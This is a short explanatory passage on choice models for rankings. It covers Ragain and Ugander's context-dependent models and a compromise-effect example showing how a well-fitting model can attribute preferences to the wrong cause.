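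Ragain and Ugander build rankings from more flexible choice models. Their context-dependent model adds an effect for each other item in the choice set, so an item's appeal can change with its competitors. On rankings of sushi, election candidates, racing drivers and search results, the flexible models predicted new data better than Plackett-Luce or Mallows. They predicted first place about as well as Plackett-Luce, and the improvement came from later places. We would expect this if first choices from a fixed set leave little for a more flexible model to explain.

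A model can fit the rankings better and still have the wrong cause. In the example with the compromise, a model with changing odds can fit the rankings as closely as we like by assuming that B is unappealing beside both A and C, but very appealing beside either one alone. It would then predict that nearly everyone prefers B to A when they see only those two, but half of a new group of annotators would choose A. The prediction is wrong because the only annotators who compared B with A in the rankings had already picked C. A developer can tell the two explanations apart by showing some annotators only A and B.
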